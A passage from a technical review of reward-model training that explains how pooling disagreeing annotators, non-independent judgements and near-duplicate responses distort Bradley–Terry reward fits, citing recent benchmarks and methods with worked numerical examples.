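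In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can follow preferences stated in the prompt. For each of 1,097 items, language models wrote four responses in different styles and then a prompt to suit each one. A good reward model should change its ranking of the responses when the prompt changes. In one item, a short, formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one fits a workshop for teenagers.

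The best of 24 reward models, the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, gave the right response the higher score in 70.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The Llama version, which is more accurate on the older benchmarks, did so in 68.0%. The best result for picking the right response out of four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The Llama version also improved on its predecessor much less on RMGAP than on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.0% on RMGAP, compared with 73.1% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2. The model therefore seems to have learned more from the extra data about what makes an answer good in general than about how to adapt to what a particular person asks for.

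One limit of RMGAP is that language models wrote its prompts and responses, and people checked only a random 20% of the items. It also measures whether a reward model recognises the style that a prompt requests, not whether real users would choose a response in that style. Its prompts state the preference explicitly, which most people don't do every time they write a prompt.

Other recent benchmarks cover narrower areas. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests preferences between legal responses, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares 27 models' RewardBench scores with measures of social bias and concludes that the two do not always improve together.

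Readers need to know a reward model's training data to judge whether any of these tests is new to it, and developers disclose that data to different degrees. Liu and colleagues describe their public sources and licences. Wang and colleagues explain in detail how they built the forum dataset, but they don't describe the in-house preference data they used to train the reward models for QwQ-32B. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the paper whether the gains on Alibaba's own tests come from transfer to new subjects or from training on the same subjects.

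## When does pooling judgements make a reward model worse?

Judgements from other tasks can make a reward model's predictions worse on the task a developer cares about, which researchers call *negative transfer*. When the judgements are ratings, complete pooling does worse on average than separate fits once each task has more than σ²/τ² judgements of its own, which is four in the earlier example.

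Partial pooling avoids most of this harm because it relies less on other tasks as a task's own judgements accumulate. But it requires knowing which task or person each judgement came from. Many datasets don't record this, so a single reward model has to fit everyone's judgements.

### Two groups that disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. Everyone answers according to their own ranking. A developer collects a very large number of comparisons without recording who gave them, and fits one Bradley–Terry model. For each pair, the table shows the share of annotators who prefer the first response and the share that the fitted model predicts.

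| Pair | Actual share | Prediction, all pairs equally common | Prediction, A–B pair ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% | 58% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% | 78% |

If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B comes first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. If the developer collects the A–B pair ten times as often as the others, A gets 1.55 and B gets 1.24. A overtakes B once the A–B pair is more than twice as common as each of the others. Best-of-n sampling would therefore return B with the first reward model and A with the second, even though the annotators have the same preferences in both datasets.

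No three rewards can match all the actual win rates. B always beats C, so a Bradley–Terry model that gives A a higher reward than B must also predict that A nearly always beats C, but A wins only 60% of its comparisons with C. The fitted rewards are a compromise that gives the most weight to the most common pairs, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

The compromise follows a simple rule when all pairs are equally common. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

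$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response a if it meets every other response once, and the right side is the actual number. A's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and C's is 0.4. A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so the rewards must be in the same order as the totals. B comes first because of its unanimous win over C. If the developer had never collected comparisons with C, A would have come first.

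The *Borda count* gives the same ordering. Under this voting rule, each voter gives two points to their first choice out of three, one to their second and none to their last. A hundred of these annotators would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40. B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But the developer didn't choose this rule, and the fit follows it only when all pairs are compared equally often. In real datasets, most responses appear in a single comparison, so A, B and C would be kinds of response, such as brief, balanced and detailed. How often two kinds are compared depends largely on which language models wrote the responses.

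The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to answer dishonestly. If slightly more than a third of the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks any number of responses by Borda count if the pairs in the dataset are sampled uniformly. They call anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*, including who the annotator is, what instructions they had, facts that only they knew, and their mistakes.

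Hidden context is harmless if it adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to the value of every response, because the fitted model then ranks responses in the order of their average values. The ranking can depart from that order when hidden context affects some responses more than others.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority in the example would rate A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the minority would rate them at 0, 10 and 9. The average rating is then 6 for A and 9.4 for B. If the majority's ratings were instead 10, 1 and 0 and the minority's were 8, 10 and 9, the averages would be 9.2 for A and 4.6 for B. Everyone would make the same choices in both cases, even though B has the higher average in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such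 comparisons, even with unlimited data.

People may choose less consistently when they care less, so inconsistency would carry some information about the strength of their preferences. A reward model fitted to pooled choices can still rank the wrong response first. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of people slightly prefer one response to another (rewards of 1 and 0.5), while 10% find it offensive (rewards of −10 and 0.5). The offensive response has a lower average reward than the alternative, −0.1 compared with 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 56% of choices still favour it, so a pooled reward model scores it higher. *The Sign Estimator* similarly argues that the standard method can overweight weak preferences relative to strong ones. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*,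 go further and question whether systems trained this way satisfy users even on average.

#### Judgements made under different instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effects of hidden context using real judgements. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They measured how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness, and how often it preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

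| Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness | Harmful response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness judgements | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Adding the harmlessness judgements lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points. Adding the helpfulness judgements made the model almost seven times as likely to prefer a harmful response. The pooled model therefore did worse on each measure than the model specialised for it, but it was the only one that did reasonably well on both.

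The researchers' method outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer can take a drop like this as a sign that a dataset mixes different criteria, even if nobody recorded them, but it doesn't identify the criteria or show which judgements followed each one.

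### Recovering the groups from the data

If developers could identify the groups from the judgements, they could fit a reward model to each one. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of theory, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that comparisons of two responses can't identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. They credit this claim to "Qin et al.", but the title in their reference list, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, belongs to a paper by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025). The original claim applies only when each person makes one choice.

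Two invented populations show how pooling can hide opposing preferences. In one, 70% of people give brevity a weight of 3 and 30% give it a weight of −3. In the other, 40% give it a weight of 3 and the rest don't care about length. If one response is a unit shorter than the other, 68% of people choose it in both populations. The percentages also match for every other difference in length, so collecting one choice from each of a million people would not reveal whether 30% of them want long answers or nobody does.

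Offering a third option distinguishes the two populations. If people choose among a short, a medium and a long response, spaced one unit apart, only 5% of the first population picks the medium one, compared with 22% of the second, because nearly everyone in the first population wants either the short or the long one.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result for three options from Fox and colleagues, who proved it in econometrics in 2012. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary enough, and that people's tastes are unrelated to the responses they see. The last assumption is doubtful for data from chatbot users because they write their own prompts.

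Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices between two responses can also be enough if each person makes many varied choices. The survey's statement that rankings are necessary is therefore too strong. The number of choices required grows with the number of weights in the reward function, which is why methods that adapt to one person learn only a few weights.

The researchers tested whether offering a third option helps, using simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice. An algorithm estimated the probability that each person belonged to each type and trained a separate language model for each type. With two options, accuracy on the opposite types was 51.5% and 55.0%. With three options, it was 58.4% on both, but accuracy on the remaining type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types reached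 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposite types. A third option makes it possible in principle to find the groups, but with only one choice per person, accuracy on the opposite types remained far below that level.

#### Disagreement, noise and ties

An even split among annotators can have several causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three that produce the same data. Everyone might be choosing at random, half might always prefer one response and half the other, or everyone might consider the responses equal and pick one only because the form requires it. The right reaction differs in each case. A developer could average out random choices, but would need to personalise the system if the disagreement is lasting.

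Asking the same people again distinguishes noise from lasting disagreement. Count a choice of response 1 as +1 and a choice of response 2 as −1, and let D be the variance between people in their long-run average answer. Then

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{D}{2}$$

Two people disagree half the time on an evenly split query. If the same person gives two different answers 20% of the time, D is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. D would be 0 if everyone chose at random and 1 if each person always repeated their own answer. An option to abstain can reveal when someone finds the two choices equally good, which repeating the question can't.

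The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their tastes. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. The method also takes a lot of data for a single query. If D is 0.1 away from a threshold, Saravanan and colleagues' bound requires about 15,000 repeated pairs and four times as many ordinary judgements to establish with 95% confidence which side of the threshold D is on. The true requirement is probably much lower, and their simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs per query along with 512 ordinary judgements. But even 64 is far more than most datasets have per query, so a developer would have to estimate D for groups of similar queries.

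### Irrelevant and unreliable judgements

Pooling can also make a reward model worse when there are no lasting groups in the data. Some judgements come from bots, some from careless people, and some concern subjects with different standards for a good answer. A developer could delete suspicious data by hand, but it is hard to tell in advance which poetry comparisons help a model score physics answers.

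Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn how much each judgement should count. Their method, published in October 2026, needs a small set of trusted judgements from the task at hand, called the target set. Each judgement i in the pooled data gets a weight $w_i$, initially 1, and training minimises the weighted loss

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

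The researchers then measure the trained model's loss on the target set, $L'$, and calculate how it would change if each weight were slightly larger. They lower the weights that increase the target loss, raise those that reduce it, and repeat:

$$w_i \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L'(\theta(w))}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

Here θ(w) is the model that results from training with weights w, so the derivative has to go back through the training steps. For a single training step of size α, it is

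$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\,\nabla L' \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

A judgement gains weight if learning from it changes the model's parameters in a way that also improves predictions on the target set. Its subject matters only through this effect. In a model for physics, a comparison of recipes could gain weight if the annotator preferred the more accurate recipe, and a physics comparison could lose weight if the annotator chose the wrong answer.

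One training step is a poor guide to the effect of a whole run, so Driss and colleagues calculate the derivative over longer stretches, typically 5% to 10% of training, and update the weights after each one. They found that much shorter stretches gave significantly worse results.

#### The test on science and programming

The pooled data consisted of 155,577 judgements by users of Arena, a chatbot comparison site. The target set had 6,796 pairs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the test set had another 6,796. Some pairs came from annotators in the NVIDIA dataset who had relevant qualifications, and others were mathematical solutions that had been checked for correctness. The researchers trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters.

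With learned weights, the loss on the test pairs was 0.578. TRAK, the best method that selects a subset of the data, reached 0.619. Driss and colleagues report that learned weights reduced the loss by 15% compared with training on all the data equally, which implies a loss of about 0.68 without weights. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693. Without weights, this small model had therefore learned almost nothing useful about the STEM pairs from the pooled Arena judgements, even though those judgements contained information it could use when they were weighted.

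A loss of 0.578 is still a modest result, the same as a model would get by giving every recorded choice a probability of 56%. Part of the improvement could also come from less overconfident predictions. In a separate run on the same task, the loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557, so the size of the gain seems fairly stable.

The comparison with unweighted training is also a little unfair, because only the weighted model benefits from the 6,796 trusted pairs. A developer who has such pairs could simply train on them. Driss and colleagues tested this alternative by mixing STEM pairs into ordinary training with about 33,000 Arena judgements. They also tried using all the STEM pairs to learn weights, and dividing them between the two purposes. Keeping 250 pairs to learn weights and training on the rest gave the lowest test loss for every number of STEM pairs they tried, so a developer with several thousand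 trusted judgements should probably divide them the same way. The experiment doesn't show how weighting compares with a separate fine-tuning stage, although Driss and colleagues describe it as a comparison with fine-tuning, in which a model trains on the general data first and the target pairs second.

#### Bots, synthetic labels and larger models

One experiment mixed human judgements with up to 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. Ordinary training then produced worse reward models, especially when bot judgements made up a large share of the data. Weighting restored performance in almost all cases.

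Google's Gemini 3 Flash also labelled the Arena pairs, and agreed with the human judgements 68% of the time. Without weights, a model trained on 45,000 human judgements did better than one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels, and combining the two was no better than using the human judgements alone. With weights, the combination gave the best result. The Gemini labels contained useful information, but treating them as equal to human judgements cancelled its benefit.

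Learning a separate weight for each judgement is impractical for large datasets and doesn't cover data added later, so Driss and colleagues also trained a formula with 4,609 parameters that calculates the weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and the two responses. It worked about as well as separate weights. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters, so learning the weights, which takes a lot of compute, doesn't have to be repeated at full size.

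The target set determines which preferences the reward model learns. If its annotators prefer long answers, weighting will favour other judgements that do the same, and the reward model will reproduce any errors those annotators share. When groups of annotators disagree, weighting favours the group whose judgements make up the target set. In the three-response example, a target set from the minority would raise the weight of the minority's judgements and make the reward model worse for the majority.

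### Several reward functions in one model

A *mixture of experts* keeps several reward functions and uses a small network, called a router, to decide how much each one counts for a given input. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, applied this to clips of simulated robots. With four experts, the score of a clip s is

$$r(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(s)\, r_k(s), \qquad \sum_k g_k(s) = 1$$

where the router calculates the weights $g_k$ from the clip. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty that stops the router from sending everything to one expert.

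PrefMoE's weighting resembles the weighted reward functions in PAL, but its weights depend only on the clip, while PAL's depend on the person. If two annotators disagree about the same two clips, PrefMoE makes the same prediction for both annotators. It can learn that smoothness matters more in some movements than in others, but not that it matters more to some people.

The researchers trained robots with the resulting rewards on six locomotion tasks, using judgements from 100 annotators. The average score was 84.3 with four experts and 77.4 with one. On five robot-arm tasks with ten annotators, the average was 74.6% with four experts and 73.4% with one, but the single expert did better on two of the five tasks. One of these was opening a door, where the single expert scored 80.8% and the four experts scored 74.7%.

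Yuan and colleagues then varied the number of annotators on the locomotion tasks while keeping the number of judgements the same. With ten annotators, the single expert and the mixture did about equally well. As the number of annotators rose to 100, the single expert got clearly worse and the mixture hardly changed. This is direct evidence that a wider range of annotators can harm a single reward model.

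The reason the mixture helps is less clear. When the researchers reversed an additional 30% of the labels at random, the mixture kept 88% of its original score and the single expert kept 74%. Random errors don't reflect anyone's preferences, so some of the advantage must come from greater resistance to noise. The benchmark also scores robots by a fixed measure of success, so a higher score shows that the robot moves better by that measure but is little evidence of whether each annotator got what they wanted.

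### Giving the model the context

A more direct remedy is to add the hidden context c as an input, so that the reward becomes $r(x, c, y)$. The context could be the instructions that the annotator followed or a description of what the user wants. One profile in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) describes a user who wants precise, practical answers and values knowledge more than creativity or personal anecdotes. If c recorded the group in the three-response example, the model could rank A first for the majority and B first for the minority, and how often each pair appeared wouldn't affect either ranking.

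The model must also learn to use the context. If the same response wins in every context in the training data, a model can ignore the context and still predict every judgement. The most useful data are comparisons where changing the context reverses the choice. Existing reward models often miss such reversals, as the RMGAP results showed.

Context about the people making the judgements helps only to the extent that it is recorded. Two people with the same profile may still disagree, and a reward model fitted to their pooled judgements then averages over whatever the profile leaves out.

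### Information that pooled datasets lack

Each remedy depends on information that may be missing from a pooled dataset.

| Remedy | Information needed | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward functions for people or types | Annotator identifiers with several judgements each, or choices among at least three responses | A new user's type is unknown at first |
| Data weighting | A trusted target set | Only the target group's preferences count |
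| Mixture of experts with a router that reads the input | Nothing beyond the comparisons | People who disagree about the same pair get the same prediction |
| Context as an input | A description of the context for each judgement and each new user | Differences that the description omits |
| Repeated questions and an option to abstain | New judgements from the same people | The method finds disagreement but doesn't resolve it |

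Shirali and colleagues conclude that a developer who has to train one system for everybody should maximise the average reward across types of user, and that this also requires information about the annotators. A little of this information already improves the result, and feedback from every type of user makes it possible to find the best single system.

Developers can assemble a target set later, but they usually can't recover an annotator's identity or instructions if the dataset leaves them out. The forum data behind WorldPM, for example, contain only the net number of votes for each reply. A reply with 60 votes for and 50 against looks the same as one with 10 for and none against, so the pooled data don't show which reply divided readers.

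## Are past judgements independent of one another?

The training loss is a sum over separate judgements. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so minimising the loss means maximising this likelihood:

$$P(\text{all judgements} \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The probability that several events all occur equals the product of their separate probabilities only if the events are independent. The formula therefore assumes that, once we know the rewards, no judgement helps to predict any other. This assumption has to hold across pairs of responses, prompts, annotators and time.

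Two judgements can agree because both chosen responses are better. This is consistent with assuming that judgements are independent given the rewards, since the rewards explain the agreement. But suppose Ann tends to pick the first response on the screen when she is tired. Her last choice then helps predict her next one, even if we know every reward, because it is evidence of whether she is tired.

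Dependence between judgements often makes a reward model overconfident. Suppose 100 people split evenly on a query, so that the estimated reward gap is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a copying error enters every judgement twice, the estimate is still 0, but its standard deviation falls to 0.14 without any new information. Real judgements are rarely exact copies, but many partly overlap.

### Several pairs from one ranking

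An annotator who ranks K responses to a prompt provides K(K−1)/2 pairwise judgements at once, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected rankings of four to nine responses to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early family of language models trained on human preferences. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, so the model trained on it up to eight times per pass.

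They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt as one training example and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs. The reward model then predicted new judgements much better. Training also took less compute, because the network processed each response once instead of once for each pair containing it. As Lambert notes, the division also stops prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

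Pairwise judgements taken from the same ranking aren't independent, because they can't contradict each other. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. Three equally good responses have six possible rankings, each with a probability of 1/6. The product formula gives each ranking only 1/8. It assigns the remaining 1/4 to two cycles that no ranking can produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

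A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry. Treating the comparisons as independent therefore overcounts the evidence. Averaging the loss over them undercounts it, since the whole ranking then has the weight of one comparison. Averaging works for training, but neither weighting gives the right uncertainty.

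### Judgements from the same person

Cattelan's (2012) review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that judgements are independent when a different person makes each one, but probably not when one person makes several. In reward-model datasets, each person usually makes several. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had about 33,000 prompts for training the reward model, or roughly 800 prompts per person.

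A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose each annotator gives m judgements, for a total of n, and every judgement has variance s². Let ρ be the correlation between two judgements by the same annotator that the rewards don't explain. The sum of one annotator's judgements has variance $ms^2 + m(m-1)\rho s^2$, where the second term comes from the correlations. The variance of the average over all annotators is then $\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)$, so the data are worth as much as

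$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent judgements. This is the *effective sample size*. The table shows it for 10,000 judgements and a ρ of 0.05.

| Annotators | Judgements each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,680 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 196 |

Even a small correlation between the same person's judgements matters when each person judges a lot. With 100 annotators and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.05 = 2,000, however many judgements each annotator gives. Hiring more annotators helps much more than collecting more judgements from each one.

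The formula applies to a simple average, such as the share of people who prefer commented programs, so it is only a guide for reward parameters. A reward model has many weights, and people differ more on some than on others. If J annotators' weights on a feature have a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the estimated average weight is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{v}{n}$$

where v is the variance of an estimate from one judgement if everyone had the same weight. Take 100 annotators, 10,000 judgements and a v of 4. If everyone gives accuracy the same weight, the judgements are worth 10,000 independent ones for estimating that weight. If the weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same judgements are worth only about 1,400 for estimating the average weight on length.

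The first term matters only when a developer wants to predict the choices of people other than its annotators. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing their annotators into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% (±0.9) for the group left out and 72.4% (±0.4) for the groups in the training data. The reward model learned a little that was specific to its annotators, but most of what it learned also applied to the others. All the annotators had passed the same screening test, so the drop could be larger for ordinary users.

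### Changes over time

Judgements made years apart may not reflect the same rewards. Lu, Shi and Tian (2025), in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, study a Bradley–Terry model in which each competitor's score changes over time. They estimate the scores at a given time by giving more weight to comparisons made near that time. They point out that a rising player and a declining one can have the same average over a season, so treating all the matches as simultaneous would make them look alike.

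A reward model can have the same problem. If the share of users who prefer long answers falls steadily from 70% to 50% over two years, judgements spread evenly over that period will give an estimate of 60%, which is too high for today's users. Giving less weight to old judgements reduces this error but leaves less data to estimate from. This weighting also corrects only for drift. Lu and colleagues still assume that comparisons are independent once we know the scores at each moment, which rules out habits like Ann's.

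### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Developers often use earlier judgements to decide what to ask next. Most responses in the InstructGPT comparisons came from models trained on human demonstrations, but some came from models already trained with an earlier reward model. The Skywork team searched for pairs similar to those their reward model had got wrong.

This does less damage to the likelihood than it might seem. If $q_t$ is the query at step t and $c_t$ is the annotator's choice, the probability of the whole record is

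$$\prod_t P(q_t \mid \text{earlier record})\; P(c_t \mid q_t, r)$$

When a developer selects queries using only the recorded data, the first factor doesn't contain r, so it is the same for every candidate reward function and doesn't affect which one fits best.

Simple averages are less robust. Suppose people choose at random between each new response and a standard one. A developer asks one person about each new response and asks a second person only if the first preferred it. Half the new responses are then preferred by 0% of the people asked, a quarter by 50% and a quarter by 100%. The average is 37.5%, although the true share is 50%. Dividing the total number of preferences for new responses by the total number of judgements gives 50%.

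Selection biases the fit if it depends on the judgement itself. Suppose an existing reward model predicts that people will prefer response 1, and 60 of 100 people do. If a filter deletes half of the 40 judgements that disagree with the prediction, the count becomes 60 to 20, and the estimated reward gap rises from 0.4 to 1.1.

Selection also matters when no single reward function fits everyone. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the best-fitting rewards depended on how often each pair appeared. If an earlier reward model influences which pairs people see, it also influences which response the next reward model ranks first.

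### The noise in a single choice

The Bradley–Terry formula for a single pair contains its own independence assumption. In one derivation, set out by Sun and colleagues, each response has a fixed true reward. An annotator adds a personal bias to each reward and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

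These differences in bias can't all be independent. The difference between responses 1 and 3 must equal the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3, but the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. Sun and colleagues resolve this by drawing each response's bias independently from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with the same spread for every response.

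Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's 1927 model. The choice between the two rarely matters. If we rescale the normal curve to match the logistic one, the better response has an 88% chance of winning at a reward gap of 2 in both models. The models differ mainly when one response is much better than the other. At a gap of 6, the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 4,800 under the rescaled Thurstone model.

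Equal spread is a stronger assumption. If a hurried annotator's biases vary twice as much as a careful one's, a true reward gap of 2 looks like a gap of 1 in the hurried annotator's choices, and they pick the better response 73% of the time instead of 88%.

The assumption that biases are independent is also unrealistic when responses are similar. It implies that someone who likes a poem much more than most people do is no more likely than anyone else to be unusually fond of a copy with one word changed.

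### Near-identical responses

The logistic formula extends to a choice among more than two responses:

$$P(\text{choose } y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

Under this formula, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two responses doesn't depend on which other responses are available. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* why it fails for text. Suppose a system has to guess people's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs while the other half prefer cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" choose each half the time. If we add "feline", the formula predicts a third for each word. But dog lovers still choose "dog", and cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the true shares are a half for "dog" and a quarter for each of the other two.

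Fitting the formula to such choices can reverse the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people like detailed answers and 40% like brief ones, and each query offers two similar detailed answers and one brief one. Each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the brief one gets 40%, so the fitted reward is 0.29 higher for the brief answer than for either detailed one. If each query offered one answer of each kind, the detailed answer's reward would correctly be 0.41 higher.

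Xu and colleagues also derive how large a majority has to be to avoid this. Suppose people care only about which of two styles a response has, and the language model writes the majority's preferred style with probability ζ. If each query has K responses, the fit favours the minority's style, given enough data, whenever the majority's share of the population is below

$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1-\zeta^K-(1-\zeta)^K}$$

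With two responses, F is 50% whatever the value of ζ, so the majority's style always wins. With four responses and a ζ of 0.8, F is 66%, so the style preferred by a 60% majority loses. The more often the language model already writes what most people want, the larger the majority has to be for its style to win.

In one experiment, researchers used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" with responses from GPT-3.5, which were usually brief, and GPT-4, which were more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was told to look for a brief answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs correctly predicted about 70% of choices on new pairs. When each of the 800 queries instead had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy on the same test fell below 50%. The researchers designed this case to expose the flaw,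 and they acknowledge that it is not pronounced with ordinary pairs.

They suggest converting a choice among several responses into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. The result depends on how a developer does the conversion. Suppose the chosen response counts as beating each of the others. In 100 queries like those in the experiment, the 70 people who choose a GPT-4 response each produce one win over GPT-3.5, while the 30 who choose the GPT-3.5 response each produce three wins over GPT-4. GPT-3.5 then wins 90 of the 160 comparisons between the two, or 56%. If everyone ranks all four responses instead, GPT-4 wins 210 of 300, which is the correct 70%. Pairs from full rankings avoid this error, although they are not independent of one another.

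#### Copies in the dataset

Near-identical responses can still distort the fit when every query is a pair. In the example with A, B and C, B came first when all pairs were equally common. If we add three near-copies of A and compare all six responses equally often, A comes first. This happens because B now loses to a version of A in more comparisons, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

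In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that the standard fit has this weakness and propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset. In the example, giving A and each of its three copies a quarter of the normal weight would put B first again. They tested the method on language-model answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit's rewards significantly more than the weighted fit's. In a real dataset, the method needs a good measure of similarity, because two answers with almost the same wording can differ in the one fact that matters.

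In voting theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives has a different meaning, which is that the ranking of A and B depends only on how people compare A with B. Pooled Bradley–Terry rewards don't have this property when people disagree. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained by the standard method almost always produced the majority's favourite of two options. When a third option was added to the data, the model almost always produced the other of the original two. A *maximal lottery*, a voting rule that picks options with probabilities that no other lottery can beat by majority vote, chose the majority's favourite in both cases.

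### What the fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, without assuming that true rewards exist. Their main condition is that the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other given the prompt:

$$P(x, y^+, y^-) = P(x)\,p_+(y^+ \mid x)\,p_-(y^- \mid x)$$

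They prove that preferences in such data follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt. A response scores highly if it is common among chosen responses and rare among rejected ones. For instance, suppose that 40% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones are brief, and the rest are detailed. The reward is log 2 = 0.69 for brief responses and log 0.75 = −0.29 for detailed ones. The gap of 0.98 means that brief responses win 73% of their comparisons with detailed ones.

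This condition concerns the two responses within a triple. The theory also treats the triples as independent draws, so it still requires separate judgements to be independent.

Ordinary datasets usually don't meet the condition exactly. If an annotator chooses a terrible response, the rejected one was probably terrible too, so the two are not independent. The Bradley–Terry model can still describe the choices correctly, but the reward is no longer the simple log ratio. Suppose half of all responses are good and half are bad, with a true reward gap of 2. Random pairs would give a log-ratio gap of only 1.6, but a Bradley–Terry fit would still recover the true gap. This is consistent with the converse that Pukdee and colleagues prove. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, some dataset with independent chosen and rejected responses has the same preferences, but it need not be the developer's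 own dataset.

When no rewards can reproduce the preferences, the fit finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with closeness measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted preference distributions. In a simulation with 131,072 triples, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't. The learned rewards approached the best-fitting rewards in both cases, so most of the extra error came from the model's form rather than a lack of data.

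Pukdee and colleagues warn about datasets in which the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two then share most of their text and strongly violate the independence condition. They treat this violation as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit, but acknowledge that independence is difficult to test with data as complex as text.

### How much the assumptions matter in practice

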